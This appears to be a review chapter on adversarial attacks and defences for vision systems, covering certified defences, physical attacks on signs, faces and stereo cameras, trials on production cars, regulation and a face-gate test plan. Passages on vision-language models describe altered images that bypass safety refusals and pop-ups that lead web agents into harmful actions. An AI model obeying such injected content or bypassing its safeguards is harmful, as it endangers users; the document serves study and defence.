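In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed classifying an image many times, each time from one narrow vertical band, and choosing the class with the most votes. If the image is 32 pixels wide and a 4-pixel band starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. An attacker can therefore move at most 8 votes from the right class to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees that the patch can't change the result. The guarantee involves no randomness. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

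Narrow bands discard most of the image, which limits accuracy. PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., 2022) covers only a small part of it. Its masks are chosen so that at least one hides a patch of a given size, wherever the patch is. If the classifier is right on a clean image under every pair of masks, no single patch of that size can change the final answer, because the classifier still gives the right class when the mask hiding the patch is combined with any other. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs to check. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

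Those are strong results for ImageNet, but the designer has to guess the patch's size in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger patch, or a second one elsewhere, unless the masks are designed for it.

### When the computer breaks the proof

Smoothing theory assumes that noise hides the original pixel values. On a computer, the sum of a pixel value and its noise is rounded, and the last digits can retain a trace of the original value. Voráček and Hein showed in 2022 that a classifier can exploit such traces. In their example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a point that had an adversarial example 0.8 away. They built this classifier to make the method fail. They also proposed a way to generate noise that restores the guarantee with almost no overhead.

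Complete verifiers have the same weakness. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found adversarial images for networks that a complete verifier had certified as robust, by searching for cases so close that rounding determined the result. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network whose extreme weights caused a verifier to miss a backdoor. As with Murray's altered networks, the danger is greatest when the supplier of the model is untrusted. Kaulen and colleagues guard against some of these errors by running every reported counterexample through one standard program. For some tools, the output reported with a counterexample was missing or differed from what that program calculated. False proofs of robustness are harder to catch because they provide no image to test.

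Sun and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. This rules out mistakes in the mathematics but not in the code that draws the noise and counts the votes. Reusing the same noise for every image also undermines the statistics, because an attacker who learns the noise can target those particular noisy copies. A failure rate of one in 1,000 per image permits up to about 1,000 false certificates per million images.

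### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Guarantee | Changes covered | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | Certain in exact arithmetic | Mostly ℓ2 | One pass |
| Randomized smoothing | Usually 99.9% confidence | Mostly ℓ2 | 10,000 to 100,000 passes |
| Complete verification | Certain in exact arithmetic, if it finishes | Mostly ℓ∞ | Seconds to hours |
| Patch masking | Certain | One patch of limited size | Hundreds of passes |

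At an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of images with smoothing, while the largest LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues, a Lipschitz network, certified 22.4%. Much of smoothing's advantage comes from large models trained on extra data, which Lipschitz networks cannot yet use as easily. Smoothing is the stronger choice against small ℓ2 changes when the user can wait minutes for an answer, but only the Lipschitz network is fast enough to certify every camera frame. Complete verification is more useful for checking a small network before release than for checking images as they arrive.

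## Trials on physical objects, products and deployed systems

Most of the attacks and guarantees described so far assume that the attacker edits an image file directly. An attacker who targets a car usually has to alter an object, the lighting or the lens instead. Other software in the car may also correct or ignore the vision model's mistakes. An attack's success rate on image files can therefore be a poor predictor of its success on the road.

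### Making an attack survive the camera

A change of a few brightness levels rarely survives being printed and photographed. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that a camera may not register such a small change, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the attacker does not control the background. Distance, angle and light also vary as the camera moves.

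Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built these variations into the attack, using a method they called expectation over transformation. It searches for an altered pattern x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of light or a view of the pattern wrapped around a solid object. The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids visible changes. One step of the search goes like this:

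1. Draw a batch of random viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions.
2. Calculate the image that a camera would record under each.
3. Find how the average changes with each part of the pattern, tracing the gradient back through the calculated images.
4. Adjust the pattern and draw a new batch.

Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithm is −2.31 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the second, which works from both angles, scores higher in the search.

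Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from varied viewpoints and tested the photographs on an ImageNet network whose weights they had used to design the objects. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and correctly in 2%, and the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. It always classified unaltered prints correctly. The physical test covered only two objects, but in simulation the attack had an average success rate of 83.4% across 200 combinations of object and target class.

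Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial pattern generally has to change the image more if it must work under a wider range of conditions. Physical attacks therefore exceed the small limits on pixel changes used in standard tests. A black sticker on a white surface can change a pixel by 255 levels, about 64 times the usual ImageNet limit of four, and a projector can brighten a whole region by far more than that limit. The attacker is limited instead by the area available, the colours a printer can produce and what passers-by will notice. RobustBench scores don't measure resistance to such attacks, and patch certificates cover only patches up to a size chosen in advance.

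### Spectacle frames and stop signs

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed adversarial patterns on spectacle frames and wore them in front of face-recognition networks. The wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of images. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. Eykholt and colleagues note that pose, distance and lighting varied little in these trials. Such limited variation is realistic for a phone or a passport gate, where people stand still and face the camera, but not for a road.

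Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers and used their weights to design black and white stickers for stop signs that resembled graffiti. To decide where to place the stickers, they first searched for changes across the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few large changes, and noted where those changes fell. They then repeated the search for those areas alone. They used both simulated transformations and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, since photographs capture effects that a simulation may miss.

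The stickers made one classifier misread the stop sign as the intended class in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They succeeded against the other classifier in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

Both classifiers received an image already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from the same year, concluded that the original stickers failed on detectors. They failed because they were designed for classifiers. Eykholt's team soon extended its method to fool a detector called YOLO. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, also describe ShapeShifter, which averaged over transformations to make another detector consistently mistake stop signs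 for other objects.

### Attacks with light, road markings and lenses

An attacker does not always need to put stickers on the object. Gupta and Passerone survey several alternatives:

- Researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h.
- Flickering light-emitting diodes put stripes across a camera's picture of a sign. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a flicker too fast for people to see makes some rows brighter than others.
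- Retroreflective patches look harmless by day and mislead sign recognition when a car's headlights shine on them at night.
- A patch that looked like dirt on the road made a lane-keeping system steer to the left.

Attackers can also tune projected light on the physical object itself. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that estimate distance from a single camera. They projected candidate patterns onto a real object, measured the network's response and used an evolutionary search to choose the next patterns. The search accounts for the projector, the camera and the room because every trial uses them. The attack made parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene. An attacker would need repeated access to a similar camera and model, but could prepare the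 attack elsewhere.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) targeted the camera instead of the objects by placing a dotted sticker on the lens. One sticker can affect the image of every object in view, while the objects themselves look normal to a person. The attacker needs physical access to the camera, which is easier to get on a parked car than behind a checkpoint.

Gupta and Passerone judge that many attacks on a vehicle's inputs need only low to medium capability, because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle's computer and can reuse cheap materials at many locations. Their assessment covers the effort of attempting an attack but does not establish how often one would succeed on a finished product.

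### Stop signs and production cars

For years, there was little evidence on products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first broad test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

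Wang and colleagues tested attacks meant to hide road signs from cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that did both, which gave five sign functions to test. The team rebuilt three published attack methods, including Eykholt's, and used each to design stickers on two publicly available detectors. For each of the 30 combinations of method, detector and sign function, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

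The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign all three times, and the other 28 never did. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original researchers' tests on unfamiliar academic models.

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car. The methods used had published success rates of 18.9% and 46.1% on unfamiliar models, while the method with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car. Success on academic models was therefore a poor guide even to which attack would work best. The two successes also show that an attacker can fool a product without knowing its vision model, and a thief or saboteur needs only one suitable target.

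Wang and colleagues investigated the failures and found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car accept a fake sign has to work only once.

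If fₖ is an attack's success rate in the k-th short stretch of the approach, and the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a fake = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Over three one-second stretches, an attack needs a success rate of about 80% in each to hide a sign half the time, but only about 20% to plant a fake one half the time. When the formulas are applied to measurements on academic detectors, the success rate of Eykholt's hiding attack falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. For another method tested on unfamiliar detectors, the formulas give success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for planting one.

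Memory of signs cannot fully explain why cars resisted the attacks, because the car without such memory resisted all six attacks against it, and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software, so the other causes are unknown. Maps probably did not help, because no map would include temporary signs on a rooftop.

The test also favoured the cars in some ways. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. If an attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is under 1%. At 35 mph, the car covers the same distance in about three seconds, and the chance rises to 51%. There were also only three runs, and an attack that works half the time fails three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers did not adjust the stickers after seeing a car's response, which an attacker who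 owned the same model could do.

The results are good evidence that published stickers for hiding signs do not work on most cars. They are weak evidence about fake signs, which Wang and colleagues did not test on the cars, or about signs altered to show a different speed limit, which fooled the car in the 2019 trial. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, although the team tested at most one model from each.

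### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

Many robots and some vehicles judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures its shift in pixels, called the disparity:

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) includes a trial with a ground vehicle that used cameras 0.3 metres apart. At that spacing, and assuming a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well. These correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres, so the software can place the object much too far away or much too close.

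A striped patch is less effective than this calculation suggests. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated pattern on a patch 7 metres away gave an estimate of 7.1 metres, probably because the patch's edges still allowed a correct match. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures made the attack much stronger, and the improved patches also misled a commercial depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) covered an object's whole surface with an adversarial texture that blended it into its surroundings in the estimated depth.

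A team led by Sara Rampazzi tested whether this weakness is limited to particular neural networks. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that the team found it in every kind of system it tried, including several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one trial, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The university's September announcement gives no success rates, so the trial shows that the error can happen but not how reliably an attacker could cause it.

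The weakness comes from ambiguity in the two pictures. Conventional algorithms share it, so fragile features learned by a network are not its only cause, and a regularly spaced fence can produce the same error without any attacker. Rampazzi's team changed the conventional software to recognise repetition and avoid choosing a false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to repeated patterns. These changes address the ambiguity more directly than adding examples of troublesome patterns to the training data.

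A second camera does not guarantee safety against attacks on the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with scratches on the cover of one lens and a clean cover on the other. The combined depth estimate was still wrong. In daylight, two countermeasures left roughly 30% to 45% of the error. One program for cleaning up the picture also removed real lights, including a vehicle's headlights, which made the vehicle harder to see.

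### Models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model answers questions about images, so an attack can change a whole description or instruction instead of one label. The model's image encoder is often public, so attackers can use it as a substitute for the full model when developing attacks. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered images until CLIP's encoder represented them like a text or image of the attacker's choice. The altered images then induced chosen responses from other, larger models, with a high success rate when the researchers combined transfer with repeated queries. Hardened encoders such as FARE defend against these attacks, but only for perturbations up to the size used in training.

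Altered images can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that one method nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The article's detailed example is about BLIP-2, a research model from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Attacks can do more harm when a model can act. A web agent views pages and clicks, types or downloads files for its user, and the owner of a page or an advertisement controls part of its visual input. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against misleading pop-ups that looked like ordinary website notices but had buttons leading to harmful destinations not shown on the screen.

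The benchmark has 360 test pages, half for agents that receive only screenshots and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker knows how the defence works but not its weights, and can revise a pop-up over at most ten attempts. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful action before the defence intervenes.

These adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, against 10 defence configurations for the screenshot-only agents and 11 for the others. Adaptation was often unnecessary, because the original pop-ups succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time without any defence, and most defences barely lowered those rates. Adapting most clearly helped against a detector called SnapGuard, where revised pop-ups raised the success rates from 24.3% to 78.3% and from 15.9% to 80.6%. A test with fixed attacks would have made SnapGuard look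 far more protective than it was, as happened with many image defences.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all the original attacks but raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, which would make an agent tiresome to use. The reported success rates are for the original pages, so the detector may do worse against revised ones.

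All the main tests used one open model with 8 billion parameters. The revised pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, but the benchmark included neither the strongest commercial agents nor pixel-level perturbations. A hurried person might click the same button, so robustness to small pixel changes would not solve this problem. The agent needs a reason to distrust the request, or limits on what it can do without permission.

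### What incident records contain

Incident records add to laboratory evidence of what is possible by giving some idea of what criminals actually do. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, includes both real incidents and exercises by researchers. Its face-recognition cases show how much the two can differ.

In one exercise, a MITRE team attacked a commercial face-identification service. The team built a substitute model, designed a printed pattern by averaging over transformations, and caused the intended misidentifications. Essentially the same method produced the adversarial turtle and stop sign.

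The criminals in the catalogue used simpler methods. Starting in 2018, two people in China got into a government tax system by replacing a phone camera's live feed with prepared video of other people's faces. They collected about $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In California, a man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million after passing ID.me's automated checks. Most other attempts ID.me counted were similarly simple.

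The Chinese case is also relevant to pixel attacks, because someone who can replace the camera's picture controls every pixel without having to deal with printing, distance or light. The digital threat model therefore applies directly. Checking that the picture comes from a real camera could protect the system more than making the face-recognition model more robust.

Vehicle records contain even less information about attackers. Gupta and Passerone's examples of real failures include a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Arizona, neither of which involved an adversarial attack.

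### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples has drifted away from security practice. Attackers want money or access, and they choose the cheapest method that works. A deployed model is also only one part of a system with rules, other checks and human reviewers, so fooling the model may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed. Their evidence includes the phishing pages disguised with simple image edits. They want researchers to state in their threat models what an attack costs and what the attacker gains, and to work more closely with companies.

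The frauds against face checks support them, because a wig succeeded and is simpler to use than a gradient calculation. An organisation that buys an adversarially trained face-recognition model but cannot detect replaced video would probably have done better to spend the money on detecting it.

The argument is weaker as a forecast, because incident records would miss many gradient attacks. When an altered image gets past a content filter, the filter raises no alarm. A driver whose car fails to detect a sign covered in apparent graffiti is likely to blame the car. Companies have little reason to publish successful attacks, and public databases depend heavily on press reports. If each attack had a 1% chance of reaching a public record, there would be about a 61% chance that none of 50 attacks was recorded.

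Although reporting is poor, the records contain many frauds against face checks, so the lack of well-documented gradient attacks suggests that such attacks are rarer, or at least less profitable, than masks and replaced video. But this pattern depends on how much money and skill each method takes, which can change. Better checks for masks and false video would remove the easier options, while AI agents that can write attacks for a few dollars reduce the expertise required. Attackers are likely to switch when gradient attacks become the easiest method that still works, which could happen first in content moderation, where they already control every pixel.

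## How robustness is assessed before deployment

Before a vision system goes into service, its developer has to show buyers how far they can rely on it. Regulators may also demand a technical file, and some products need an independent body's approval. The core of the file is an assurance case, which states a claim about the system and gives the evidence for it. The claim should be more specific than "The model is robust" so that people can check and dispute it. For example, it could state that an impostor using a certain kind of disguise has less than a 1% chance of passing a particular gate in three attempts.

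Most laws and standards list the subjects that a pre-deployment assessment file must cover, but they rarely specify how strong the test attacks must be or how well the system must perform against them.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses adversarial examples. Its Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include listed uses such as remote biometric identification (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). These systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lives (European Commission, *Article 15*).

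The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, backups or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, and calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so it covers a sticker or a mask as well as an invisible change to pixels.

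*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of error. Different committees are writing the standards for each, so a team that worked through the standards one at a time could miss a conflict between them, as when the adversarially trained networks did far worse than an ordinary one in fog.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not mention adaptive attacks. But it requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a provider that had tested only a fixed set of attacks would have weak evidence of that resilience.

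Providers do not yet have to comply with the European Union's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules because the standards and the national authorities were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. The exemption could discourage providers from replacing a vulnerable vision model, because a significant design change makes the full requirements apply.

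Sector-specific laws cover cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery, and regulators who write the rules under those laws must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Medical devices remain directly under the Act, but the Commission can limit requirements that medical-device law already covers equally well.

### The missing European standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act has no such standard yet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first one written for the Act, which concerns quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

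The draft standard most relevant to adversarial examples is prEN 18282, published in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, what testers should assume the attacker knows, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. According to its introduction, nobody can eliminate all the risks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical file.

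The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which is narrower than the Act's wording and does not fit large stickers well. Its broader term "model evasion" would cover them. A provider could satisfy the narrow definition by testing only small pixel changes, yet have no evidence about the attacks cameras are likely to face.

The standard for robustness to accidents is further behind. According to Serbia's standards body (ISS, 2025), comments on a combined draft on accuracy and robustness closed in January 2026. The committee has since moved robustness into a separate document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for that project, 16 months before the first deadline.

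In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the standards committees, rather than legislators, are likely to decide what counts as an adequate attack test.

### ISO/IEC 24029 and the choice of attack

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview. The second part covers formal methods, and a draft third part (2025) covers statistical testing.

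The draft is strict about procedure. Developers must:

- specify the perturbations that the network should withstand, and justify a pass mark before testing
- test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
- consider the effect of any change in numerical precision when they move the network to new hardware
- recheck the network regularly in use, more often where the risk is higher

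The requirement on numerical precision addresses a real risk, since rounding produced false certificates in Murray's experiments. The guidance on attacks is much less detailed, with only a short suggestion that testers measure the error rate at a fixed perturbation size, using methods such as FGSM or PGD.

A limit on how much accuracy a network may lose under attack means little unless the developer also specifies the strength of the attack. Suppose the limit is 35 percentage points. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues would pass if tested with FGSM, which lowered its accuracy by 31.2 points, but fail if tested with twenty steps of PGD, which lowered it by 41.5.

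### Guidance for general use, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

NIST's 2025 guide to adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is voluntary. It gives developers and regulators a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences and notes the need for strong adaptive tests, but it sets no pass mark.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers unsafe behaviour of AI in road vehicles that results from inadequate outputs, design errors or hardware faults. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the AI component and build an argument that it meets them. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, a separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity. A maker of sign-recognition software needs both standards, because altering a stop sign is an attack that can make a vehicle behave unsafely.

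The European aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate, to show that the model is stable and robust in adverse conditions, and to include AI-specific threats in their security assessment. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should also have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. This figure applies to aircraft functions rather than vision models, and it covers chance faults, not deliberate attacks. Demonstrating such a low failure rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers rely on redundancy and design analysis.

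In the United States, makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities. The agency's guidance recommends threat modelling and penetration testing. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion among the threats to consider. Manufacturers choose which attacks to test and what counts as passing, then justify those choices in their submissions.

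| Text | Test against an adaptive attacker | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not specified | None |
| Draft EN 18282 | Clauses on adversarial tests and attacker knowledge | Clause on acceptance criteria |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Not required | Developer sets it in advance |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Advised | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not required | Manufacturer sets it |
| EASA guidance | Applicant covers AI-specific threats | For aircraft functions, not for robust accuracy |
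| FDA guidance | Penetration tests advised, method left open | None |

Robustness thresholds can reasonably differ between systems, since a border gate and a medical scanner face different attackers. Letting developers decide how strong the test attacks are is harder to justify, because their own attacks have often been too weak.

### GARD and SABER

The US defence research agency DARPA has run programmes on both the algorithms and the finished systems. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) ran from about 2020 to 2024. Its best-known public results are tools for testing: Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences; APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes; and a self-study course from Google on evaluating defences. GARD did not produce a vision model that resists every attack.

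Its successor in spirit, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is building a red team to attack AI-enabled military systems. The team can combine adversarial inputs with physical, cyber and electronic-warfare methods. This is an adaptive test of the whole system, a kind of test that none of the civilian texts clearly requires. Detailed findings about particular military systems are unlikely to become public.

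### A worked example: a face-matching gate

Suppose an airport wants a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. A network turns each picture into an embedding, and the gate opens if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is at least 0.5.

Article 15 would probably not apply, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The 2026 amendment's categories for bodies that assess biometric systems also omit one-to-one verification, though they include remote identification. The airport would therefore have to write its robustness requirements into the purchase contract.

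**Threat model and budgets.** The attacker wants to pass as the holder of someone else's passport. The airport should assume that the attacker has obtained a copy of the gate's software. Three routes are open, and each needs its own limit:

- At the camera, the attacker can wear anything that staff would tolerate, such as make-up or patterned glasses.
- In the video feed, the attacker can replace the whole picture. A limit on pixel changes is pointless here, because an ordinary video of the real holder would match without any. The defence has to be a check that the picture comes from the gate's own camera.
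- In the passport, an accomplice can submit a photograph that is slightly altered or that blends two faces. A budget of 8/255 suits the slight alterations, while blends need a separate test.

**Standard tests.** AutoAttack needs adapting, because its DLR loss uses the third-highest class score and a gate has only two outcomes. For the passport route, testers can run PGD on the similarity itself. Let x be the accomplice's photograph, w a picture of the person who will use the passport, and φ the network:

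maximise cos(φ(x + δ), φ(w)) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

Evaluators should report the share of pairs that reach a score of 0.5 and the share of honest travellers the gate rejects at that threshold. Square Attack can use the same score and doesn't need gradients.

**Adaptive tests.** Most gates also have a liveness detector, which tries to tell a real face from a mask or a screen. An attacker at the camera has to pass both checks, so a suitable goal is to raise the smaller of two margins:

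min(similarity − 0.5, liveness score − 0.6)

If a disguise has a similarity of 0.62 and a liveness score of 0.30, the margins are 0.12 and −0.30, so the search tries to raise the liveness score. Adding the two scores instead could let a high similarity hide a failed liveness check. The checklist for adaptive evaluations covers the remaining precautions.

**Certificates.** The smoothing method of Xia and colleagues can limit how far a small change to the passport photograph moves its embedding. If the accomplice's clean photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to the other person, the embeddings are 84 degrees apart. The gate's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, so the attack has to turn the embedding by at least 24 degrees.

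With noise of σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the attack could turn the embedding by up to about 41 degrees if noisy copies of the photograph have an average similarity of 0.9 to the clean one. The gate is then not guaranteed to be safe. If the average is 0.98, the limit is about 21 degrees, and the gate is provably safe for this pair.

But the certificate covers very little. In a face image of 112 by 112 pixels, the budget allows about 4,000 of the 37,632 colour values to change by one brightness level each. Blended faces and patterned glasses are far outside that budget. The airport should also test the certifying software on cases with known answers, because SoundnessBench, a benchmark cited by Talluri, revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

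**Camera trials.** Testers now wear the best disguises from the adaptive search and make 1,000 attempts at a real gate. Suppose none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

The airport can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%, but only for the disguises, people, lighting and cameras in the trial. Gupta and Passerone recommend that requirements for vision systems also cover changes in lighting, weather and sensors, so the trials should include low sun and a dirty lens. The estimate does not cover better disguises invented later.

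The attempts may also be less independent than they look. If ten people made 100 attempts each and success depends almost entirely on the person, the trial effectively has ten observations. The same formula then gives an upper limit of 26%.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but only about a 3% chance if limited to three. At the trial's upper limit of 0.3% per attempt, three attempts give a chance of about 0.9%, which just supports the claim of less than 1% at the start of this section. The limit on attempts has to apply to each passport across all gates, because otherwise an attacker could get more attempts by joining another queue.

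Limits on the number of attempts help less when the 1% is a share of impostors rather than of attempts. If one impostor in 100 resembles the passport holder closely enough to pass every time, that person succeeds on the first try. A criminal group could test its members on its own copy of the software and send the best match.

The gate should log both scores so that staff can look for repeated near misses with one passport or at one gate. The airport should repeat the tests after any change to the camera, lighting, network, threshold or number format, and whenever researchers publish a stronger attack on a similar system. It should also decide in advance which test results would require closing the gates and who can order the closure.

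### Relying on the model or on the layers around it

The AI Act allows a provider to rely on backups, attack detection and a response plan, without requiring the vision model itself to resist attack. For a gate like this one, there are good reasons to put most of the effort into those measures. The best ImageNet models still misclassify about 40% of images under a standard attack, so no operator could rely on the model alone. Robust models are also usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, which would mean longer queues at a gate. The documented frauds against face checks used wigs, masks and replaced video, which alter the image far more than the small pixel changes that robust models are trained to resist.

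One argument for intrinsic robustness is the poor record of the alternatives. Informed attackers have defeated most published detectors, and each added layer gives them another component to study. The protection from several layers is also easy to overestimate. If 1% of attacks fool the matcher, 5% fool the liveness detector, and the failures are independent, only 0.05% fool both. But an attacker who designs one disguise to fool both checks removes that independence, and the combined rate could be as high as 1%. Finding the actual rate requires testing both checks together.

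Human review also has weaknesses. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014) reports that officers comparing people with photographs accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. Reviewers at a gate would also see few real attacks. If 10,000 people use the gates each day and the system wrongly stops 2% of them, staff review 200 honest travellers a day. If there is one impostor every ten days, they clear about 2,000 honest people for each impostor, and may well start to assume that the system is wrong whenever it stops someone.

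A robust model can make the other layers more effective. If a matcher resists faint patterns, the attacker has to use a larger disguise, which a liveness detector or an officer is more likely to notice. This is a reason to use a robust matcher even where its certificates are weak, as long as it does not reject so many honest travellers that the reviewers stop paying attention.

How much to rely on a robust model rather than on safeguards around it depends on whether attackers can practise undetected and whether someone can intervene before harm occurs. An airport has staff, controls the camera and can limit attempts, so it should secure the video feed and the liveness check before paying for a more robust matcher. A content-moderation service has fewer such safeguards against its uploaders, so the model's robustness matters more. A car cannot wait for a human reviewer, so it needs other sensors,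 a model that resists altered signs, and a safe way to slow down when they disagree.
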